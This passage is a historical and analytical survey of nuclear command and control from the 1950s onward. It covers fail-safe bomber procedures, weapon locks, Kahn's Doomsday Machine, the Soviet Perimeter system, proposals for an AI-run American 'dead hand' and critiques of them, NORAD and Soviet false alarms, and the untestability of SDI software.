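4. At the turning point, a crew that has received the "go" order continues to its target. A crew that has heard nothing returns to base.

The alternative was to tell crews to continue unless someone recalled them. The two procedures differ in what happens when a crew misses a message. The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* reported that in recent tests the "go" order had reached 95% of the aircraft. Suppose that 100 bombers take off on a false alarm and that each has an independent 5% chance of missing a message. Under the recall procedure, about five would fly on to attack the Soviet Union, with a 99.4% chance that at least one would. Under fail-safe, all 100 would return. If the attack were real, about five bombers under fail-safe would miss the "go" order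 and turn back.

Better radios would not be enough to make the recall procedure safe. If each aircraft had a 1 in 1,000 chance of missing the recall, the chance that at least one of the 100 would miss it would still be about 10% for each false alarm and 63% over ten false alarms. Wohlstetter argued, without giving these figures, that with hundreds of bombers and repeated false alarms, accidental war would become almost certain.

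The chief of staff told the Joint Chiefs that on March 1, 1958, he had instructed SAC's commander to launch the alert force automatically under this procedure in a defense emergency. He wrote that it would put part of the force in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. That claim was too strong, because fail-safe protects against a lost message but not against a mistaken "go" order or a crew that disobeys. The other side also cannot see the turning point. The Soviet Union complained at the United Nations that year about American bombers flying toward it, and the United States replied that such flights had taken place only in planned exercises. Wohlstetter himself conceded that no reconnaissance could reveal the final destination of a fail-safe flight. A Soviet radar operator might mistake a precaution against surprise attack for the start of one, which is the reciprocal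 fear that Schelling described.

A missile cannot turn around and land. Engineers could fit one with a device to destroy or divert it in flight, but as with the recall procedure, a fault in the device would start the war. They could instead build a warhead that stayed unarmed unless it received a further signal, but every false alarm would still use up the missiles, and the enemy would see them coming. Wohlstetter concluded that leaders would need much clearer evidence before firing missiles than before launching bombers, would take longer to decide, and might never give the order.

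RAND also expected that Soviet missiles could cut their usual 30-minute flight to 15 minutes or less by taking a lower path from closer launch sites, which would leave less time to respond. The proposed warning radars might mistake meteor trails for missiles, the sun could blind them, and Soviet ships and aircraft could jam them. R-290 therefore relied more on concrete shelters than on radar. It estimated that 250 early Soviet missiles could destroy 80% of an unprotected bomber force, but that the Soviet Union would need 16,800 if the bombers had shelters able to withstand 200 pounds per square inch of blast pressure. Three to five minutes of reliable warning would then be useful, because people could reach shelter without anyone having to decide whether to start a war.

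### Locks on the weapons

Fail-safe was based on the assumption that a bomb would go off only if somebody with authority wanted it to. Keeping more weapons ready in more places made that assumption harder to defend. A component can fail, or a crash, fire or lightning strike can damage the firing circuits. A tired technician can make a mistake. A person with access can set off a weapon on purpose because he is mentally ill or thinks he knows better than his government.

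Fred Iklé, a social scientist at RAND, studied the risk of accidental or unauthorized nuclear detonations with the psychiatrist Gerald Aronson and the statistician Albert Madansky. Iklé later recalled, in a passage reprinted in the blog post *Nuclear Explosion* (Isegoria), that American nuclear weapons had no safety locks until 1957 and that one person acting alone could have caused a detonation. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé 1958), RAND memorandum RM-2251, proposed putting locks on the weapons and making wider use of environmental sensors, which keep a warhead from firing unless they detect the conditions of genuine use, such as a missile's acceleration in flight.

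The two devices deal with different failures. A sensor can stop a bomb from going off when a mechanic drops it or its aircraft burns on a runway, but it would not stop a rogue crew that flew a normal mission, because the flight would create the conditions the sensor checks for. A coded lock stops that crew if they do not have the code. Wohlstetter and Rowen also suggested locks that would open only with a combination from a responsible military command.

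These proposals led to permissive action links, the coded locks that still protect many American nuclear weapons. Zarate and Sokolski credit Iklé, Aronson and Madansky with the concept, and say the locks work alongside a rule that two people must agree to sensitive operations. Under that rule, one disturbed officer cannot carry out such an operation alone. The chance that two officers would both attempt it is much smaller, provided that neither can persuade or threaten the other. The calculation therefore depends on the officers being independent of each other, just as the calculation for radars depends on the radars being independent.

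Locks reduce the risk of unauthorized use, but they don't help if a false warning convinces the president to authorize the release of the codes. They also create a new way to lose a deterrent, because surviving weapons are useless if an attack kills everyone who holds the codes or cuts their communications. Wohlstetter and Rowen therefore wanted command centers and communications that could survive an attack, and expected them to cost much more than existing ones.

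### Accidents and decisions

Public discussion of accidental war in these years drew heavily on novels. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, reviewed several of them and thought that one, Peter Bryant's *Red Alert*, was a better analysis of how a war might start than any nonfiction then available. In its plot, a SAC general tries to force his country into a war with Russia. Schelling's main complaint was that people described the accident in detail and skipped what came next: "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war." A meteor on a radar screen would lead to war only if a government decided to act on it.

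A system can therefore have many accidents without being likely to start a war. Keeping armed bombers in the air all day probably causes more crashes than keeping them on the ground. But it also protects part of the force from surprise attack, so the government has less reason to rush when a warning comes in. Schelling thought this benefit could outweigh the harm from extra crashes. For the same reason, he preferred spending on weapons that could survive a surprise attack to spending on better warning, which would still leave a leader only minutes to decide how to respond.

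Schelling also proposed ways for the two governments to reassure each other. If an explosion was an accident, one government could immediately tell the other and ask it not to respond. If both had gone on high alert, they would need a plan for standing down together, because whichever stood down first would be vulnerable to attack.

Schelling's slogan does not cover the scenario in *Red Alert*, in which a general launches bombers without authority. The general makes that decision, not the government whose incentives Schelling was analyzing. Secure missiles give a president time to think, but stopping the general requires locks and procedures of the kind Iklé studied.

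Goldstein and Miller, writing in New Left Review in 1962, doubted that locks and procedures could be good enough. They thought deterrence and safety were incompatible, because deterrence required the superpowers to multiply and scatter their weapons and keep them ready to fire, while safety required devices that would hold every weapon back until it was needed. They also thought that no control system could anticipate every kind of human behavior, and that opportunities for error would increase as the arsenals grew. They worried less about a defective bomb than about the people who would have to interpret what had happened.

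Wohlstetter had already conceded that alertness, dispersal and mobility, which protected a force from attack, also raised the risk of accidents, though he denied that all strategies raised it equally. Schelling disputed the claim that danger must rise in step with the number of weapons. He argued that accidents also depend on money, since a government can buy better communications and tighter control for the same number of weapons. A smaller arsenal that an enemy could destroy in one blow might leave both sides more nervous. This is a good reply to the claim about numbers but a weaker one to Goldstein and Miller's worry about judgment, because people who have time to think may still judge badly.

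Neither side could settle the matter from the accident record. Goldstein and Miller cited 50 known weapons failures, none of which had caused a nuclear explosion, but this didn't prove that the safety devices worked. If each failure had carried a 6% chance of a nuclear explosion, there would still have been nearly a 5% chance of getting through all 50 without one. The record ruled out very dangerous weapons but not moderately dangerous ones. Decades later, a history by William Stevens, a former official at Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers American nuclear weapons, recorded a similar judgment from inside the weapons program. In the passage quoted by the National Security Archive, the risks of an unintended detonation "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known."

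## Automatic retaliation, from Kahn's Doomsday Machine to today

The locks and procedures of the 1950s left people in charge of retaliation, so an enemy could hope that a surprise attack would kill those people or that the survivors would see no point in hitting back. While at RAND, Herman Kahn imagined a machine that would take away both hopes. He described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that Air Force Magazine reprinted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014).

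### Kahn's thought experiment

Kahn supposed that the United States could build, for perhaps $10 billion, a device whose only function was to destroy all human life. Its builders would protect it, perhaps by burying it thousands of feet underground, and link it to a computer that collected signals from hundreds of sensors around the country. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded in the United States, the computer would trigger the device.

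According to a Hudson Institute summary of the book, Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to cause accidents, and controllable. The Doomsday Machine easily meets the first three requirements, since it threatens everyone, no appeal can stop it, and an enemy can understand it at once. It is also relatively cheap, as Kahn's former RAND colleague Daniel Ellsberg noted in a book excerpt published by the broadcaster WTTW.

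Kahn even thought the Doomsday Machine minimized "the probability of accidents or miscalculations", in the fuller wording given in Quotewise's *Herman Kahn*. A false alarm of five nuclear explosions is less likely than a false alarm of a missile on radar. But he made an exception for coding errors, which is a large exception for a machine that must run for decades and can never be fully tested.

Kahn rejected the machine because it was not controllable. Even if deterrence rarely failed, he argued, a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically." Giving the trigger to leaders instead of a computer would not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the whole world.

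Kahn's basic Doomsday Machine would deter only a direct attack. His RAND paper *The Nature and Feasibility of War and Deterrence* (1960) distinguished this from deterring other extreme provocations and from making smaller aggression unprofitable. To cover those cases, he imagined a "Doomsday-in-a-Hurry Machine" that would use a computer to follow world affairs and would end the world if the Soviet Union committed any act on a published list. The Soviet Union would then rush to build its own machine and publish its own list, and the first rule on each list would probably forbid the other side's machine.

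Kahn had once worried that some colonel would write a formal requirement for a Doomsday Machine, but he found that everyone rejected the idea. He saw more danger in what he called a Homicide Pact Machine, which would guarantee that the two countries destroyed each other but would spare the rest of the world. Many people no longer found this idea bizarre.

### Credibility against accidents

A rational leader whose country already lies in ruins gains nothing by retaliating, so the threat to retaliate is hard to believe. The case for automatic retaliation starts from this problem of credibility, which Schelling addressed. A machine that cannot relent is an extreme form of the commitment he described. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, quote the political scientist Dan Reiter's version of the argument: "a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal."

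How much automatic retaliation adds to deterrence depends on how likely the attacker already thinks retaliation is. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker if nobody retaliates and −90 if somebody does, and peace is worth 0. If the attacker puts the probability of retaliation at r, attacking is worth 10 − 100r, which is better than peace only when r is below 10%. Raising r from 5% to 100% would deter this attacker, but raising it from 60% to 100% would make no difference because the attacker would already be deterred. Automation therefore helps most when a country's leaders and communications are so vulnerable that an enemy might expect to escape retaliation.

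Against this benefit stands the chance that the machine will fire by mistake. Suppose automation cuts the yearly chance of a nuclear attack from 0.5% to 0.2%, but the system misfires on average once in 200 years, which is another 0.5% a year. The table also shows the result if the government switches the system on only during crises, for a total of 5% of the time. (All the figures are invented.)

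| Arrangement | Attack | Misfire | Total yearly chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Automation, always on | 0.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Automation, on 5% of the time | 0.2% | 0.025% | 0.225% |

Over 50 years, the chance of war is about 22% without automation and 30% with a system that is always on. Such a system raises the chance of war if it misfires more often than about once in 333 years.

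The comparison treats a misfire and an attack as equally bad. That is roughly right if either would lead to an all-out exchange, but a Doomsday Machine's misfire would be far worse than most attacks. The comparison also assumes that the machine doesn't change other risks, such as the chance that a frightened enemy strikes first or that the machine's owner launches on a false warning.

The crisis-only figure also depends on the assumptions that switching the machine on in time preserves the whole deterrent benefit and that misfires are no more likely per day in a crisis than at other times. If misfires were more than 12 times as likely per day in a crisis, the advantage over having no machine would disappear.

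Nobody could check the misfire rate from experience, either. A system that misfires once in 200 years on average has an 86% chance of going 30 years without a misfire. To be 95% confident that the rate was below the break-even point, engineers would need about 1,000 years of operation without a misfire.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built a system similar enough to Kahn's Doomsday Machine to share its reputation. Blair (1993) described the system, which Soviet engineers had devised in the 1970s, in a *New York Times* article titled *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer then at Brookings, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated it. It is usually called Perimeter or Dead Hand, although some specialists think the second name is misleading.

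Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives a more recent account. Combined with Blair's, it suggests this sequence:

1. In a crisis, the leadership sends a preliminary command. This makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, and authorizes a reserve command post to issue one under certain conditions.
2. The reserve post checks for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and for the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post.
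3. If it finds both, the post may issue the launch order.
4. Special rockets take off and broadcast the order during a flight of about 30 minutes. Missiles in their silos receive it directly, without any action by local crews.

American intelligence watched a test of the last step on November 13, 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. The rocket relayed it to a missile in Kazakhstan, which flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

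Specialists disagree about how much of the third step was automatic. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that the rest required no human involvement. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, went further in a 1992 interview, published in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull's *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (1995). He said that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the system without anyone needing to push a button, though it was to be switched on only in a crisis. Barrett's RAND paper *False Alarms, True Dangers?* leaves the final decision to a human operator in a bunker. Podvig says it is unknown how much freedom of action the operators had, but that Soviet documents show the system never ran in a fully automatic mode.

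Podvig has the better evidence. Korobushin's statement survives only as a summary based on notes from a conversation that lasted about an hour. In *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, Podvig (2006) published part of a 1985 document in which Oleg Belyakov, a Communist Party official responsible for military industry, complained that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had not received enough attention. He would have had little reason to complain if Perimeter had already been such a system. Podvig also suggests that some of the confusion comes from missiles that can launch without their local crews. These are automatic in one sense, but somebody may still have to decide whether to launch them.

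A person in the bunker might not be much protection against a mistaken launch. In one of Barrett's scenarios, terrorists set off a nuclear bomb near Moscow during a crisis. The explosion triggers the sensors and cuts the bunker's links to headquarters. The two signals look like independent evidence of an American attack, but they have a single cause. The officer on duty has an hour to decide and no way to learn more. Barrett also considers a meteor. About one a year explodes somewhere on Earth with the energy of at least 20 kilotons of TNT, roughly that of an early atomic bomb, but to create the same false alarm, one would have to explode near Moscow while communications happened to be down.

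According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorized launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. This was a target rather than a measured rate, and it did not cover the risk that an authorized officer would misread the evidence.

### The uses of a secret machine

In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), which borrowed the Doomsday Machine from Kahn, the Soviet Union builds one but fails to announce it in time. Strangelove points out that a secret machine cannot deter anyone. Belyakov's proposal included "a notification to the adversary", so he evidently saw the problem too, but the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

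Barrett, drawing on Blair and others, suggests that Perimeter's main audience may have been Soviet generals. A general who trusts that the country will retaliate even after losing its leaders has less reason to strike first or launch on warning. On this account, Perimeter made war less likely by reassuring the Soviets themselves, and did not need to frighten the Americans.

That benefit could change the worked case. Suppose the country without automation also has a 0.4% yearly chance of launching on a false warning, for a total of 0.9%, and that a secret machine cuts the chance of a false-warning launch to 0.1%. The chance of an enemy attack stays at 0.5% because the enemy does not know about the machine. If the machine is always on, the total rises to 1.1%. If it is on 5% of the time, the total falls to about 0.63%. An arrangement like the Soviet one, secret and normally off, could therefore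 reduce the danger without adding to deterrence.

But the Soviet Union may have had little of this risk to remove. Podvig argues that its procedures favored waiting for nuclear explosions before retaliating, partly because its radars could not give enough warning. Korobushin, however, remembered the priority as a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches.

Perimeter's present condition is also uncertain. In 2009 ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reported that it was still in place at a lower level of alert. Viktor Yesin, a former commander of Russia's missile forces, later said in an interview quoted in Warrior Maven's *This might be Russia's scariest doomsday weapon* that it was working and had "even been improved", but he did not explain how.

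### The proposal for an American dead hand

Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, proposed that the United States consider an automated response system of its own. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were reducing the time to decide how to respond. A submarine-launched ballistic missile takes about 15 minutes to arrive, but a hypersonic cruise missile, which can fly at five times the speed of sound, might leave only six minutes.

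They considered three other remedies: forces better able to survive a first strike, a policy of striking first on strong intelligence, and weapons that would put Russia under the same time pressure in the hope of getting it to negotiate. In their fourth option, the president would approve responses in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, choose among those responses and direct the forces.

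They hedged this a good deal, admitting that AI often fails and cannot learn nuclear war by repeated play, as a program learns the board game Go. They also said that which option the country chose was not their main concern. In *Strangelove redux*, an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Field (2019) summarized their solution more bluntly as giving AI control over the launch button.

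The proposed American system would be more dangerous than Perimeter because it would act on its own assessment of an incoming attack, before any weapon had landed. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of the leadership. The American system would be launch on warning with the president's decision made in advance, so a false alarm that a president might have doubted could lead straight to a launch.

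O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new weapons had not changed the balance much. Russia's hypersonic glide vehicle was slower than an ordinary ballistic missile over a long distance, so it gave leaders more time. Its nuclear torpedo was very unlikely to reach the headquarters of the command in charge of American strategic nuclear forces, which is far inland at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska. Cruise missiles launched near Washington had been a threat for decades. American missile submarines at sea would survive in any case.

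O'Brien also doubted that a machine could cope with the information available in a crisis. A Go program always has the full board position, but in a war enemies would feed false data to sensors beforehand and destroy sensors and communications once the fighting began. He wanted AI to help analysts sort intelligence. To protect command, he preferred simpler measures such as mobile command posts, midair refueling for the president's aircraft, and sealed orders for submarine captains to open if the government is gone.

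O'Brien has the stronger case, at least for a country with submarines that an enemy cannot find. Lowther and McGiffin's first option, more survivable forces, would reduce the pressure to decide quickly without handing the decision to a computer. They objected that this option meant accepting many American deaths in a first strike, but an automated launch would not stop missiles already in the air, so it could save those lives only by deterring the attack.

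### An experiment on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz, political scientists at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania, tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more believable. An Air Force research office helped fund the work. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

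In one version, Putin keeps the final decision. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm that this system is on. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line, and said whether Britain should help cross it.

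The researchers ran the experiment on two samples of the British public and one sample of members of parliament (MPs). The table shows the effect of automation.

| | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use | Up 12.3 points | Up | No significant change |
| Support for crossing the line | Down | No significant change | Down about 9 points |
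| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Up over 13 points | Up | No significant change |

In the first study, 20% of participants strongly opposed crossing the line under the automated threat, compared with 10.9% when Putin kept the decision, but more than 40% supported crossing it in each version. The second study used milder wording and left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision. Because the sample was small, each MP saw both versions, in random order. MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at about 39% in both.

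Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that automated threats can give a state more leverage, though they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent" and oppose building such systems. They suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have found backing down easier to justify to voters. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), an earlier version of the research, reports the clearer result that MPs found explicit threats more credible and effective than ambiguous ones, whether or not the threats were automated.

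The results only partly support the commitment theory, which predicts that people will back down because they find the automated threat more believable. Only the first study, which had the strongest wording, found both greater belief in the threat and more backing down. The 2024 public sample believed the automated threat more but did not clearly back down, while the MPs backed down without believing it more. All the participants also had confirmation that the system was on, which a real government might never get.

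In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an essay on the findings, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) emphasize that automation could help an aggressor. The system in their scenario protects an invasion, whereas Dead Hand was meant to avenge an attack on the Soviet Union. Russia, unlike the United States, China, Britain and France, has made no public commitment to keep nuclear use under human control. The scenario's trigger is also much easier to set off by mistake than Kahn's five nuclear explosions, because NATO might deploy strike aircraft as a precaution or for an exercise.

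## Studies of nuclear command and control, 1968 to 1993

The analysts of the 1950s usually wrote about the United States and the Soviet Union as if each were a single person making decisions. Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, objected that a government is a collection of large organizations and officials with their own aims. Over the next 25 years, researchers at Brookings and several universities applied this point to nuclear weapons. They focused less on what a president should choose than on whether warnings would be accurate and orders would arrive.

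### Three models of one crisis

Graham Allison was a Harvard political scientist and a RAND consultant, and RAND reproduced his paper. He began with the question most analysts asked about the 1962 crisis, which was why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba. Two Soviet specialists at RAND, Arnold Horelick and Myron Rush, had answered it by testing possible Soviet goals against the details of the deployment. They rejected the idea that Moscow was only probing American intentions, because it was installing both medium-range and intermediate-range missiles, and the intermediate-range ones cost more and were easier to spot.

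Allison called this way of reasoning Model I, the rational-actor model, with the nation as the actor. He put Schelling's work on deterrence in the same category because Schelling supported his claims by calculating what a rational opponent could choose rather than by surveying past cases.

In Model II, a government's actions are the output of organizations following standard procedures. To explain an action, the analyst looks for the routine that was already in place. In Model III, officials with different jobs and interests bargain, and the outcome may be one none of them wanted.

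Allison explained the difference with a chess game. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume that a single player is choosing them to win. After several games, the observer might suspect that separate organizations are moving their own pieces by fixed routines, or that several players are bargaining over every move.

Allison applied all three models to the American blockade of Cuba. President Kennedy's advisers also considered a small air strike on the missile sites, which in Model I is simply an option with costs and benefits. But the Air Force had planned for a much larger attack and would not promise that a small one would destroy every missile, so Kennedy was choosing among options that other people had drawn up.

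A false alarm also plays out differently in Model II than in Schelling's game, where a government hears an alarm and then decides what to do. In Model II, the alarm sets off a checklist, and crews may be starting their engines before anyone in authority has estimated the chance of an attack.

Allison's models became standard teaching material, but they have been more useful as a list of places to look for problems than as theory. Bendor and Hammond (1992) examined the logic of all three in *Rethinking Allison's Models* and concluded that each needed substantial reformulation. Model III is especially hard to test because an analyst who already knows the outcome can usually find some bargain that fits it.

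### Attacks on the command system

John Steinbruner of Brookings studied the communications used to command nuclear forces. In "Nuclear Decapitation", a 1981 article in *Foreign Policy*, he estimated that as few as 50 nuclear weapons could probably destroy the American government's ability to direct its strategic forces to any coherent purpose, even though the United States had thousands of warheads, many of them on submarines that the Soviet Union could not find. After such an attack, individual submarine captains and bomber crews might still do terrible damage, but nobody could coordinate them or tell them to stop.

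In *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983), Paul Bracken, who had worked at the Hudson Institute, argued that the United States and the Soviet Union had each connected their sensors, intelligence and weapons so closely that an alert on one side would quickly show up on the other side's screens. The second side would take precautions, which the first would detect in turn. He compared this to the mobilizations of 1914. This is Schelling's spiral of mutual fear, but driven by standing orders and electronic links instead of the nervousness in his burglar story.

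Bracken also thought people misunderstood the president's role. During a high alert, many commanders might be able to fire nuclear weapons, so central command would act more as a safety catch than a trigger. If an enemy destroyed it, those commanders might fire the weapons the enemy feared.

Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, published *Strategic Command and Control* with Brookings in 1985. He complained that standard assessments compared numbers of surviving weapons and assumed the command network would keep working. Once he included the network, he doubted that the United States could absorb a full attack and then retaliate in an organized way. Commanders who shared that doubt had a strong reason to fire before the first warheads landed, which made launch on warning more likely whatever the country's declared policy. According to the National Security Archive's later summary of his view,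 safeguards weakened once planners adopted an option to launch under attack in the late 1970s.

In 1987 Brookings published *Managing Nuclear Operations*, which Steinbruner edited with the physicist Ashton Carter and Charles Zraket, the head of MITRE. Its contributors, some of them former officials, covered warning sensors, peacetime safety, alerts, delegation of authority and ways of ending a war. The book treated nuclear forces both as a threat that governments make and as systems that people operate every day, with maintenance schedules and ambiguous data.

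### Always and never

Governments want nuclear weapons to always fire when a legitimate leader orders it and never otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called the conflict between these goals the always/never dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Locks, codes and two-person rules help prevent a launch without a legitimate order, but they add steps that an attack can interrupt. Adding spare command posts and delegating authority make it more likely that a legitimate order is carried out, but also increase the number of people and circuits that could launch by mistake.

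Suppose that each command post has a 30% chance of surviving an attack and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of sending a wrongful launch order. (The figures are invented, and the posts fail independently.)

| Arrangement | Chance that an order can go out after an attack | Yearly chance of a wrongful order |
|---|---|---|
| One post | 30% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Five posts, any one of which can order a launch | 83% | About 1 in 2,000 |
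| Five posts, any two of which must agree | 47% | About 1 in 10 million |

The two-post rule does better than a single post on both counts, but it still leaves the country unable to retaliate more than half the time. Assuming that the posts err independently also makes the rule look better than it is, because the same false warning could mislead both at once.

Governments can do better on both counts by spending money, for example on command posts that are harder to destroy. With any given equipment, though, they have to choose which to favor. In peacetime they put "never" first. In a crisis, leaders who fear a sudden attack have reason to disperse weapons and release authority, which loosens the safeguards just when a false alarm is most believable.

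Launch on warning avoids the problem of surviving an attack, because the command system sends the order while it is still intact. This depends on the sensors and computers being right.

### Four false alarms in Colorado

In 1979, the American warning system relied mainly on satellites that detected the heat of missile engines and radars that tracked the missiles. Computers at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, combined the data and sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) headquarters, the Pentagon's command center and the Pentagon's alternate center. Some sensors also reported directly to all four posts.

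Officers evaluated a suspicious signal in up to three conferences, each with more senior people than the last. After false alarms in the U.S. missile warning system, Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted these conferences for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

| Conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | 1,544 | 2,159 |
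| Missile display, possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack, with the president | 0 | 0 |

Officers held nearly seven routine conferences a day and looked into a possible threat about every four days. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) counts a third threat assessment conference in 1980, on June 6, but according to a White House memo written that day, the alarm did not lead to one.

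Sennott and Crissey used such figures in a queuing model, in which a false alarm causes a war if resolving it takes longer than the time left to use the missiles. The result is extremely sensitive to how quickly people can clear an alarm. With 138 alarms a year, a 10-minute limit and exponentially distributed clearing times, the yearly chance of exceeding the limit is about 0.6% if the average clearing time is one minute and 61% if it is two. Marsh, a Navy officer, objected in the thesis *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985) that most of the conferences behind these figures were not false alarms in NORAD's sense. The numbers had also risen because of new sensors, more Soviet tests and changed rules for calling a conference. The model's worst assumption is that an unresolved alarm leads automatically to a launch, which leaves out every human decision that Marsh was trying to describe.

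On November 9, 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the incident to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, and the staff could not tell at once that the raid was simulated. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. Working radars had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches.

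Brown wrote that the officers judged the attack false in less than six minutes. (The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's formal assessment.) By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, without the president aboard. Brown also wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher alert.

Newspapers blamed the false warning on someone loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this a distortion, because test software had somehow fed the live display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander reported that engineers could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received the money. Soviet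 leader Leonid Brezhnev sent Carter a worried message, and Washington replied that the message was "inaccurate and unacceptable".

The next failure was in the communications equipment. It first appeared for six seconds on May 28, 1980, and returned on June 3 at about 2:26 a.m. Hart and Goldwater's report and the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, give this timeline:

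| Time after first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows two submarine-launched missiles, and soon 200 |
| Under 2 minutes | SAC orders bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 6 minutes | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 minutes | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| 32 minutes | The threat assessment conference ends |
| 33 minutes | SAC ends its alert |

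NORAD constantly sent the other posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens showed no missiles because they received the data by another route, and its staff could not see the outgoing messages.

Officers concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no attack, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. The Pacific Command's emergency aircraft took off anyway, because that was the procedure once a threat assessment conference began. On June 6 NORAD ran the same equipment to find the fault and reproduced it. A software patch meant to catch the error did not do so immediately, and SAC's crews started their engines again during an alert that lasted 17 minutes.

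Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had correctly judged what the machines got wrong. By their own account, the equipment also helped, since the direct sensor lines let the officers check. The June fault was also easy to catch because its random 2s looked nothing like an attack, unlike the November simulation, which was designed to look like one.

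The senators also worried that officers might fail to respond to a real attack. They asked whether controllers could have handled one if stray data had confused them first. Brown told Carter that the June failures had weakened his confidence in the computers, and he was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause officers to ignore a real warning.

NORAD removed missile counts from its test message, added error checks and a display of outgoing messages, and built a separate test center. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data, under most conditions, before alerting crews. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the job of deciding whether an attack was under way separate from the job of responding to it.

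### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

The best-known Soviet false alarm happened on September 26, 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. David Hoffman's account in *The Dead Hand* (2009) relies largely on the memories of the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov. A new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had misidentified as missile engines.

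Petrov distrusted the new system, and the ground radars did not confirm the launches it reported. He also thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. That last reason comes from the rational-actor model, and it was less reliable than the others. Steinbruner had argued that a fairly small attack could destroy a country's command system, so a small number of missiles did not prove that the warning was false.

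Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and a report from him would have gone to officers who could still wait for radar confirmation. His judgment was important because it removed one source of pressure on them, but popular accounts often overstate his role by saying that he alone prevented a war.

### Software that nobody could test in battle

In March 1983, President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), sought ways to destroy missiles and warheads at every stage of their flight. Software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles and warheads, tell warheads from decoys and assign weapons to targets, mostly too fast for people to intervene.

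The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel in June 1985. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), he said that he had long worked on military software and had no general objection to weapons research. But he thought no one could ever trust this program.

His argument starts with a difference between software and most other engineering. In a bridge, a slightly heavier load causes a slightly larger strain, so an engineer can test a few loads and infer what happens between them. Software has an enormous number of separate states, and changing one input can send the program down a different path. Programmers cope by releasing a program, watching it fail and repairing it.

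Software for SDI could not be tested and debugged under realistic conditions, because nobody could stage a realistic nuclear attack and a war would be over before anyone could fix the errors. The designers would also have to guess what enemy missiles and decoys looked like, and the enemy could change them on the day of the attack. Mathematical proofs of correctness would not help much. The proofs Parnas had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody knew enough to write a specification for SDI that they could trust.

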